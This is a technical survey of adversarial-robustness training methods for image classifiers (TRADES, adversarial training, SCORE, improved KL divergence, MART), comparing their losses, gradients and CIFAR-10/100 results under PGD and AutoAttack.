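Suppose a three-class network assigns a clean image probabilities of 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others. An attack changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The clean term is $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$ and the KL divergence is 0.21, so the total loss is 0.57 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.61 with $\beta = 6$. Adversarial training would use only the attacked prediction, for a loss of $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$.

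Several steps from the theorem to this loss are heuristic. Zhang and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with a loss that is calibrated for many classes, so minimizing it also minimizes the ordinary error. But they did not prove a bound on the robust error for more than two classes. They also dropped $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and moved $\lambda$ from inside the surrogate to the front of the penalty, where it acts as a weight. PGD may not find the maximum during training, so the computed loss could be too low even if a multi-class bound existed.

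*TRADES* uses the cross-entropy between the two predictions, while *SORA* and other later papers use the KL divergence. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is. The perturbation does not affect this entropy, so the attack is the same either way. Parameter updates can reduce it, however, so training with the cross-entropy also pushes clean predictions towards higher confidence.

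### The training algorithm

For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every image, on a scale where full brightness is 1.
2. It repeats the PGD step $x' \leftarrow \Pi\big(x' + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))\big)$. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues took ten steps of 0.007 with a budget of 0.031.
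3. It computes the clean loss from $x$ and the penalty from $x$ and $x'$, adds them with weight $\beta$, and updates the parameters to lower the sum.

Without the noise, the search would never leave the clean image. At $x' = x$ the two predictions agree, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of 0 and its gradient is zero. Noise of about a quarter of one brightness step is enough, because it creates a nonzero gradient and PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Adversarial training does not have this problem because its loss compares the prediction with the true label and normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

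### Adversarial training and logit pairing

Adversarial training pulls the prediction on a perturbed image towards the true label. TRADES pulls the clean prediction towards the label and uses the penalty to keep the perturbed prediction close to the clean one. Because the penalty needs no label, training can also use unlabelled images. The penalty alone would not train the network to distinguish the classes, since a network that gives the same probabilities for every image has zero penalty.

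The two methods also use different attacks during training. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the attack from that of the loss in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with two versions of APGD and another targeted attack. On two published networks, accuracy under this combination of attacks was within 0.06 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

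| Training loss | Attack used in training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Raises the loss on the true label | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Adversarial training | Raises the KL divergence | 88.21% | 48.53% |
| TRADES | Raises the loss on the true label | 83.01% | 52.76% |
| TRADES | Raises the KL divergence | 82.74% | 51.91% |

With the TRADES loss, the choice between the label-based attack and the KL attack changed clean and robust accuracy by less than a point each. The label-based attack gave slightly higher robust accuracy, but the KL attack did better when Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 extra images. The choice mattered more in adversarial training, where the KL attack led to higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy.

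TRADES is closer to adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. Logit pairing finds a perturbation that raises the loss on the true label, then trains on the labels of both the clean and the perturbed image and penalizes the Euclidean distance between their logits. TRADES instead searches for the perturbation that maximizes its own penalty, and it compares probabilities rather than logits. The resemblance matters because logit pairing could mask gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers abandoned the method after finding this.

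### What the trade-off weight does

Zhang and colleagues trained small ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$. The table gives results for six of these values, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean | Robust, PGD (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
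| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. Robust accuracy therefore rose by about 4.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost in the first range and about 1.1 points in the second. Between $\beta = 4$ and $\beta = 5$, the gain was a third of a point for each point lost.

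Adjusting $\beta$ gives a much better trade-off than choosing randomly between two networks. At 87.01% clean accuracy, the network with $\beta = 1$ has 44.68% robust accuracy, while a random choice between the networks with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$ would have about 37.3%. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same range of $\beta$ raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

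Zhang and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 for their main CIFAR-10 results. With $\beta = 1$, it had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for their adversarially trained baseline. With $\beta = 6$, it had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy, which fell only to 56.43% under 1,000-step PGD.

The details of the attack mattered more than the number of steps. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reports that the TRADES test code started PGD from a random point, contrary to the description in the TRADES paper. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter used a slightly stronger version of PGD, which left the network with 55.0% accuracy. RobustBench lists 53.08% under AutoAttack at Zhang and colleagues' budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255.

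Most of the reported gain remained under AutoAttack, a stronger test. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES by 3.5 points and that of the 2018 network by 3.0 points from 47.04%, so the lead shrank only from 9.6 points to 9.0. Under AutoAttack, TRADES has 2.2 points more natural error and 11.3 points less boundary error than the 2018 network. A TRADES entry also won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, where rival teams supplied the attacks and could see only the predicted labels.

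### Early stopping closes most of the gap

The 2018 network was a weak baseline. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy in adversarial training usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates. It then drops, even while the training loss keeps improving. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. TRADES also overfits, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when they ran its code to completion.

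The original TRADES code avoided this decline by stopping early. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped at epoch 76, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Mądry and colleagues' recipe ran for 200 epochs without early stopping, so part of TRADES's apparent advantage probably came from when training stopped.

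With early stopping, Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. They chose the stopping point using test results, which favours their network. In a separate experiment, choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images instead lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. They describe both networks as WideResNet-28-10, but Zhang and colleagues reported a WideResNet-34-10 for TRADES, so the architectures may not match.

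On RobustBench, early-stopped adversarial training has 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while TRADES has 84.92% and 53.08%. The differences are too small to rank the methods, and the early-stopped network is twice as wide as the TRADES network.

### Comparisons with matched settings

Pang and colleagues looked for other reasons why published results differed so much. One was weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters slightly at each update. The TRADES code set it to 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The two codebases also differed in batch normalization, a layer that rescales internal values by their mean and variance. During the training attack, the TRADES code used stored averages of the mean and variance, while Rice and colleagues' code calculated them from the current batch.

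These settings mattered more than the choice of method. Increasing weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.72% to 52.19%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The same change raised a TRADES network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.54% to 53.80%. Later researchers adopted the higher value. For example, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses it for all its methods, including TRADES with $\beta = 6$.

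The next table compares the two methods, which share the same architecture and main training settings within each row. Pang and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, and Gowal and colleagues used a similar combination of attacks of their own.

| Comparison | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.38% | 51.93% | 85.48% | 53.80% |
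| Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-20 | 87.62% | 53.14% | 86.43% | 54.39% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| Gowal and colleagues, with 500,000 extra images | 90.93% | 58.41% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

In every row, TRADES is more robust but has lower clean accuracy. It loses about one point of clean accuracy for each point of robustness it gains in Pang and colleagues' results, and two or more in Gowal and colleagues' results.

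Gowal and colleagues took their results as evidence against the claim that early-stopped adversarial training matches TRADES. TRADES led by 1.1 points in robust accuracy, and the gain is probably real, since ten runs of adversarial training had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. However, they ran TRADES only twice and reported the better result.

But a gain in robustness alone does not improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also trained the baseline against perturbations of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, while still measuring robust accuracy at 8/255. It reached 83.60% clean and 51.81% robust accuracy, 0.9 points higher and 0.1 points lower than TRADES, respectively. With the extra images, the larger budget gave 89.39% clean and 58.77% robust accuracy, one point higher and 0.7 points lower than TRADES. They saw no similar benefit from training TRADES with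 a larger budget, but did not publish those results.

Adversarial training can therefore get very close to TRADES at $\beta = 6$ by changing a setting it already has. None of these studies traced both full curves under AutoAttack, so TRADES could still have an advantage at other values of $\beta$. TRADES also combines well with other improvements. For their best networks, Gowal and colleagues used it with larger models and averaged the parameters over the course of training. The averaging alone improved adversarial training by 1.4 points, slightly more than switching to TRADES did.

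### Runs that only look robust

Li and colleagues found that TRADES sometimes produces a network with masked gradients. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings ($\beta = 3$) but different random seeds.

| Run | Clean | PGD (10 steps) | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

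The unstable network is more accurate than the other on clean images and under PGD, but has only half the other's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so a researcher who selected networks by PGD accuracy would choose the less robust one. Square Attack lowers the unstable network's accuracy far more than PGD does, which is typical of masked gradients.

To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues repeated training ten times for each combination of $\beta$ and batch size (the number of images per parameter update). They called a run unstable if the model's accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of the ten runs were unstable for each combination on CIFAR-100.

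| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lower learning rates helped at $\beta = 3$ but not at $\beta = 1$. These runs kept the learning rate constant. With the usual learning-rate cuts during training, all three runs at $\beta = 3$ were stable, but all three at $\beta = 1$ still failed, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none at 3 or 6. The TRADES network on RobustBench is therefore in the safer range, and its AutoAttack result would reveal this kind of failure anyway. The ResNet-18 results at low $\beta$ are less certain because Zhang and colleagues tested them only with PGD.

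Comparisons still often use low values of $\beta$. *Generalist++* (2025) includes TRADES with $\beta = 1$ among its baselines for high clean accuracy, and reports results under both AutoAttack and PGD. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also fixes $\beta$ at 1, arguing that tuning it would be unfair to adversarial training, which has no such weight. But the training budget can serve a similar purpose, so tuning both methods would be fairer than fixing TRADES at a value that can be unstable.

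Li and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty. The attack searches for a perturbation that makes the two predictions disagree, and training then reduces the disagreement. A network can achieve this by giving consistent predictions throughout the budget, or by developing such a jagged loss surface that the search fails. They monitored the search with the first-order stationary condition,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle,$$

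where $x^k$ is the last point of the attack and $L$ is the attacker's loss. The value estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the surface were flat. It is near zero when the attack has converged.

In the unstable run they studied most closely, this value rose sharply at epoch 102. The gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches of that epoch, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs, the network classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones. These observations fit their explanation, but most of the detailed evidence comes from one run.

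Some runs recovered without help. Clean training accuracy dipped, the stationarity value fell almost to zero, and training continued normally. Li and colleagues suspected that a difficult batch had caused a large parameter update that moved the network out of the jagged region, so they tried to reproduce this effect. Their program checks the stationarity value after each epoch. If the value exceeds a threshold, the program adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It never selects a network whose value is above that threshold.

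This raised average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99% for the same seeds that had produced unstable networks, close to the 20.09% of regular runs. PGD accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, and average clean accuracy fell from 54.24% to 52.90%, about half a point below regular runs.

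## Replacing the TRADES penalty

Two later methods keep the two-term form of TRADES but replace the KL divergence in its penalty. SCORE uses squared error, on the view that the usual robust objective makes predictions too uniform. The improved KL loss splits the divergence into two parts and changes one.

### Why an accurate classifier can fail the robust objective

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from the true label distribution $p_d(x)$, the probability of each label given the image $x$. A blurry photograph might show a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. With unlimited data, ordinary training would lead to a classifier $p_\theta$ that reproduces these probabilities exactly. Adversarial training instead minimizes

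$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AT}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_d(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ ranges over the perturbation budget around $x$. This asks for local invariance, meaning that the prediction at every $x'$ should equal the label distribution at $x$.

Suppose that at some nearby $x'$ the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A perfect classifier outputs exactly these probabilities, and the objective penalizes it by a KL divergence of 0.12, even though it predicts "cat" at both points. The perfect classifier therefore generally does not minimize the objective, so accuracy and robustness conflict by definition.

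Pang and colleagues' alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the prediction at $x'$ with the true distribution at the same point:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_d(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big).$$

Under SCORE, the perfect classifier has an error of zero. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training points, a small network trained on $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AT}}$ learned a curve visibly different from the true one, while training on SCORE nearly recovered the true curve. Training on SCORE worked because the experimenters had chosen the distribution and could compute it at every point.

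SCORE keeps the usual measure of robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same within the perturbation budget, so AutoAttack results remain comparable.

### From KL divergence to squared error

For real photographs nobody knows $p_d(x')$, so a training program can't minimize SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the necessary gradients of $p_d$ with generative methods, but the estimates were too noisy. They then turned to distances that obey the triangle inequality. For any such distance $D$,

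$$D\big(p_d(x'),p_\theta(x')\big) \le D\big(p_d(x'),p_d(x)\big) + D\big(p_d(x),p_\theta(x')\big).$$

Taking the worst case over $x'$ and averaging over images gives the upper bound below, and a similar argument gives the lower one:

$$\big|\mathcal{R}^D_{\mathrm{AT}} - C^D\big| \;\le\; \mathcal{R}^D_{\mathrm{SCORE}} \;\le\; \mathcal{R}^D_{\mathrm{AT}} + C^D .$$

The superscript means that $D$ replaces the KL divergence. The constant $C^D = \mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'} D(p_d(x),p_d(x'))$ is the largest change in the true label distribution within the perturbation budget, averaged over inputs. Training can't affect it, so reducing $\mathcal{R}^D_{\mathrm{AT}}$ also reduces an upper bound on SCORE. This argument doesn't work for KL divergence, which violates the triangle inequality. With two classes, the divergence from a probability of 0.5 to one of 0.1 is 0.51, but the divergences from 0.5 to 0.3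 and from 0.3 to 0.1 add up to only 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24.

The lower bound also implies that a network can be trained too far. Once $\mathcal{R}^D_{\mathrm{AT}}$ falls below $C^D$, reducing it further forces SCORE up, because the predictions have become smoother than the truth. In another toy run, $C^D$ was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when $\mathcal{R}^D_{\mathrm{AT}}$ reached roughly that value. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting.

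Plain distances trained poorly in practice. With a learning rate of 0.05, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean distance reached 77.98% clean accuracy and 52.74% under ten-step PGD. Squaring the distance raised these to 83.38% and 54.01%. Squared error doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but a second theorem covers increasing convex functions of a distance, and for the square it gives

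$$\big|\mathcal{R}^{\ell_2}_{\mathrm{SCORE}} - C^{\ell_2}\big| \le \sqrt{\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{SE}}_{\mathrm{AT}}}.$$

The SCORE version of TRADES uses squared error in both terms:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\|p(x)-e_y\|_2^2 + \beta\max_{x'}\|p(x)-p(x')\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The bounds alone give no reason to prefer squared error to the original KL objective, because Pang and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to prove a very similar bound for KL. It is also unclear how large $C^D$ is for photographs. If imperceptible changes don't affect how people label an image, as Raghunathan and colleagues argue, $C^D$ is close to zero at a budget of 8/255. The usual error and SCORE, measured with the same distance, are then almost equal. The case for squared error therefore depends mostly on experiments.

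### What squared error changes for individual images

A two-class example shows a more direct difference between the losses. The table gives the magnitude of each loss's gradient with respect to the correct class's logit on the attacked image.

| Correct class's probability, clean → attacked | KL divergence | Squared error | Gradient, KL | Gradient, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
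| 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 → 0.01 | 4.50 | 1.92 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

In the first two rows, the attack lowers the probability by 0.2. The squared error is the same for both, but the KL divergence is more than twice as large for the confident prediction, even though only the unconfident prediction changes its label. In the last row, the attack succeeds completely. This image strongly influences training with the KL divergence but has almost no influence with squared error, because the softmax has saturated. Pang and colleagues also note that the logarithm in the KL divergence can focus training on examples the network hasn't learned.

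### SCORE under AutoAttack

The most controlled test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without extra data, with five runs per method and $\beta = 6$ for both versions of TRADES.

| Method | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

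In TRADES, squared error raised clean accuracy by two points. Robust accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. In adversarial training, squared error raised robust accuracy by one point and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Clipping the squared-error loss at a fixed threshold added another 0.1 to 0.2 points of robust accuracy and somewhat more clean accuracy.

For larger networks, Pang and colleagues added a million synthetic images and compared their results with those of KL-trained networks by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

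| Data set and network | KL | Squared error, β = 4 | Squared error, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97 / 60.73 | 88.10 / 61.51 | 88.61 / 61.04 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94 / 63.58 | 88.57 / 63.74 | 89.01 / 63.35 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.18 / 30.81 | 62.08 / 31.40 | 63.66 / 31.08 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.46 / 33.49 | 63.99 / 33.65 | 65.56 / 33.05 |

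At $\beta = 4$, clean and robust accuracy both rose in every row, even though the KL networks had trained for twice as many epochs. The gain was mostly in clean accuracy. *Generalist++* likewise includes SCORE among its baselines for improving clean accuracy.

Much of this gain may come from the lower $\beta$. In repeated runs of the smaller CIFAR-10 network, squared error with $\beta = 6$ averaged 86.64% clean and 60.78% robust accuracy, only 0.7 and 0.05 points above the KL network. Lowering $\beta$ to 3 added two more points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. Pang and colleagues suggest that a low $\beta$ works well for large models trained with generated data. This might also be true with KL divergence, but they didn't vary $\beta$ for that loss. A given $\beta$ also has a different strength in each loss. The ResNet-18 result is better evidence that squared error improves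 the trade-off itself, since its TRADES version dominates both KL baselines.

### The two parts of the KL gradient

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, kept the KL divergence at first and asked what its gradient does. Write $z$ and $p$ for the logits and probabilities on the clean image, and $z'$ and $p'$ for those on the attacked one. Let $\Delta_{jk} = z_j - z_k$ be the gap between two clean logits, and $\Delta'_{jk}$ the same gap under attack. The gradients are

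$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z'_j} = p'_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k\,(\Delta_{jk}-\Delta'_{jk}).$$

The first is the gradient of a cross-entropy loss that uses the clean prediction as a soft label, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single correct class. The second is the gradient of a weighted squared error between logit gaps. A loss with exactly the same gradients as the KL divergence is therefore

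$$L_{\mathrm{DKL}} = \frac14\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{sg}[p_jp_k]\,\big(\Delta_{jk}-\mathrm{sg}[\Delta'_{jk}]\big)^2 \;-\; \sum_j \mathrm{sg}[p_j]\log p'_j ,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", tells the training program to treat a quantity as a constant.

In TRADES, the gradient of the squared part passes only through the clean logits, because the stop-gradient blocks it from the attacked ones. The gradient of the cross-entropy part passes only through the attacked logits. Each update still changes both sets of logits, because the same network produces them.

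The weights $p_jp_k$ matter more. For the image whose correct-class probability falls from 0.99 to 0.79, the weight is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, and the gradient on the clean logit is 0.03. For the image whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the weight is 0.24 and the gradient is 0.19. The squared part therefore has little effect on confident predictions. Having many classes creates another problem, because when the network misclassifies a clean image, the largest weights involve the wrongly predicted class.

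The improved KL loss makes two changes:

$$L_{\mathrm{IKL}} = \frac{a}{4}\sum_{j,k}\bar p_{y,j}\,\bar p_{y,k}\,\big(\Delta_{jk}-\Delta'_{jk}\big)^2 \;-\; b\sum_j \mathrm{sg}[p_j]\log p'_j .$$

The replacement penalty lets the squared part adjust the attacked logits too, and it takes its weights from $\bar p_y$, the network's average prediction over all training images of class $y$. If that average is 0.8 for one class and 0.2 for the other, both example images get a weight of 0.16, and with $a = 1$ their gradients on the clean logit become 0.52 and 0.13. Because it uses class averages, the penalty depends on the true label, unlike the version by Zhang and colleagues. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each part.

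### Which change helps

Cui and colleagues tested the changes on CIFAR-100 without extra data. Their baseline was TRADES with a perturbation budget that grows during training and with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its parameters. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) later added the variant in the fourth row below, which keeps each image's own weights but raises them to the power 0.4. In the two-class example, this shrinks the ratio of the unconfident to the confident weights from 24 to less than 4.

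| Penalty | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| With the squared part unblocked | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Unblocked, with flatter image weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Unblocked, with flattened class-average weights | 65.76% | 31.91% |

Unblocking the gradient made almost no difference. Flattening the weights produced most of the robust gain, and class averages then added 0.2 points of robust accuracy and 1.6 points of clean accuracy. A temperature test in the 2023 paper also suggests that flatter weights help. When Cui and colleagues computed the class averages from ordinary probabilities, clean accuracy was 59.99%, below the KL baseline. Dividing the logits by 4 first, which makes the probabilities more even, raised clean accuracy to 65.76%, while robust accuracy rose only from 31.35% to 31.91%.

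The size of the clean gain is uncertain. The same paper gives clean accuracy as 63.40% in two other tables that compare the final loss with this baseline, which would reduce the gain from 2.9 points to 0.5. The robust gain is consistently 1.6 points under a stronger attack but only 0.7 points under 20-step PGD, and masked gradients would usually cause the opposite pattern. In a sweep of $a$, even the least robust setting of the new loss beat the KL baseline on both measures, with 67.52% clean and 31.29% robust accuracy.

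Cui and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with synthetic images, changing only the loss in an existing recipe. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million images, clean accuracy rose from 72.58% to 73.85% and robust accuracy from 38.83% to 39.18%. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million images, robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. The CIFAR-10 result could be a movement along the existing trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists their WideResNet-28-10 entries as ninth on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and fourth for CIFAR-100.

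The CIFAR-10 results without synthetic images are similar. A WideResNet-34-10 with the improved loss had 84.80% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy, compared with 85.36% and 56.17% for TRADES with AWP. The new network also trained with a growing budget, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

### Tests and extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) retrained several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same WideResNet-34-10, training budget and three random seeds. Basic augmentation crops and flips the training images, and Cutout also blanks out a patch of each one.

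| Method | Basic: clean | Basic: AutoAttack | Cutout: clean | Cutout: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 85.63% | 53.28% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 85.40% | 56.39% |
| Improved KL | 85.04% | 56.18% | 82.67% | 55.85% |
| Evidential training | 88.16% | 55.38% | 87.37% | 56.49% |

With basic augmentation, the improved KL loss scored higher than TRADES with AWP by 0.15 points on clean images and 0.33 under attack, both within the variation between seeds. With Cutout, it was worse on both measures. With AugMix, its robust accuracy was three points higher and its clean accuracy 1.8 points lower, but the robust accuracy of TRADES with AWP had a standard deviation of about three points between seeds. This independent test therefore showed no dependable advantage on CIFAR-10. It did not compare the two losses in the same detail on CIFAR-100, where the original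 gains were larger.

The last row shows Sournac and colleagues' own method, which uses the improved KL loss as its robustness term. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and the logarithm of one plus that amount replaces the logit. A new clean loss rewards evidence for the correct class and penalizes evidence for the others. With basic augmentation, the method's clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher than that of TRADES with AWP, but its robust accuracy was half a point lower. With Cutout, its clean accuracy was two points higher, with no loss of robust accuracy.

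Most of that improvement probably comes from the clean loss. In the AugMix runs, the full method's clean and robust accuracy averaged 71.51%. Using ordinary KL divergence in the robustness term lowered the average to 70.61%, while using cross-entropy in the clean term lowered it to 69.56%.

*D2R* (2025) questions whether squared error should fully replace KL divergence. It combines the two, arguing that KL responds to small changes in probability that squared error misses. The two-class example partly supports this, because the losses differ most when the clean prediction is confident.

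## MART and other losses that weight examples by difficulty

The TRADES penalty compares the clean prediction with the attacked one and does not use the true label. When the network already misclassifies the clean image, reducing the penalty can make the clean prediction worse. For example, suppose a three-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.20 and a wrong class 0.70 on a clean image, and these become 0.05 and 0.90 under attack. The clean term has a gradient of −0.80 on the correct class's clean logit, which alone would raise that logit. With $\beta = 6$, the penalty contributes a gradient of +1.46, because lowering the logit brings the clean prediction closer to the attacked one. The sum is positive, so the update lowers the correct class's logit.

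The penalty also pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one, which is less wrong. Its gradient on the correct class's attacked logit is −0.90. If the clean and attacked logits move together, the net gradient is −0.24, which pushes weakly towards the right answer.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, noted that the definition of an adversarial example assumes the network classifies the original image correctly, but every training set contains images that the network gets wrong. They treated misclassified and correctly classified training images differently and measured the final robustness. The misclassified images had a large influence on it. Changing the loss on these images mattered a great deal, but changing the attack on them made almost no difference. Their method, misclassification aware adversarial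 training (MART), therefore changes the loss but not the attack.

### The MART loss

MART finds the perturbed image $x'$ as ordinary adversarial training does, by raising the loss on the true label. It then minimizes

$$-\log p_y(x') \;-\; \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

The first two terms make up the boosted cross-entropy. The first is the usual cross-entropy, and the second grows as the probability of the most likely wrong class approaches 1. The last term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by one minus the correct class's probability on the clean image. The table shows the loss calculation for an image classified correctly with high confidence and for the misclassified image above. It lists the correct class first and uses $\beta = 6$.

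| | Confidently correct | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 |
| Attacked probabilities | 0.75, 0.22, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.29 | 3.00 |
| Term for the strongest wrong class | 0.25 | 2.30 |
| KL divergence | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Weight, $1-p_y(x)$ | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Weighted KL term, times β | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Total | 0.58 | 6.12 |

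The KL divergence is nearly the same for both images, so TRADES would give them similar penalties of 0.87 and 1.02. MART almost removes the penalty for the confident image but keeps four fifths of it for the misclassified one.

On misclassified images, MART's KL term still pulls the clean prediction towards the worse attacked one, which was the objection to TRADES. But MART applies the label to the attacked image, where the two cross-entropy terms push hard towards the correct class. The gradients on the correct class's clean and attacked logits sum to −1.12, more than four times the push under TRADES. MART has no label term for clean images, so its loss doesn't directly reward clean accuracy, and the confident image also receives hardly any penalty.

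MART is not very sensitive to the exact value of $\beta$. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied $\beta$ for several methods on CIFAR-10 and found that MART and TRADES were both most robust at about 6 to 8.

### MART's lead disappears under AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues also retrained MART, TRADES and plain adversarial training using the same setup. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. The C&W attack uses a loss by Carlini and Wagner that compares logits directly.

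| Network and method | Clean | PGD (100 steps) | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 82.92% | 50.34% | 48.51% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 79.67% | 51.88% | 49.33% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 77.93% | 52.83% | 48.66% | 46.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training | 87.49% | 54.37% | 52.03% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 85.35% | 56.17% | 53.61% | 51.88% |
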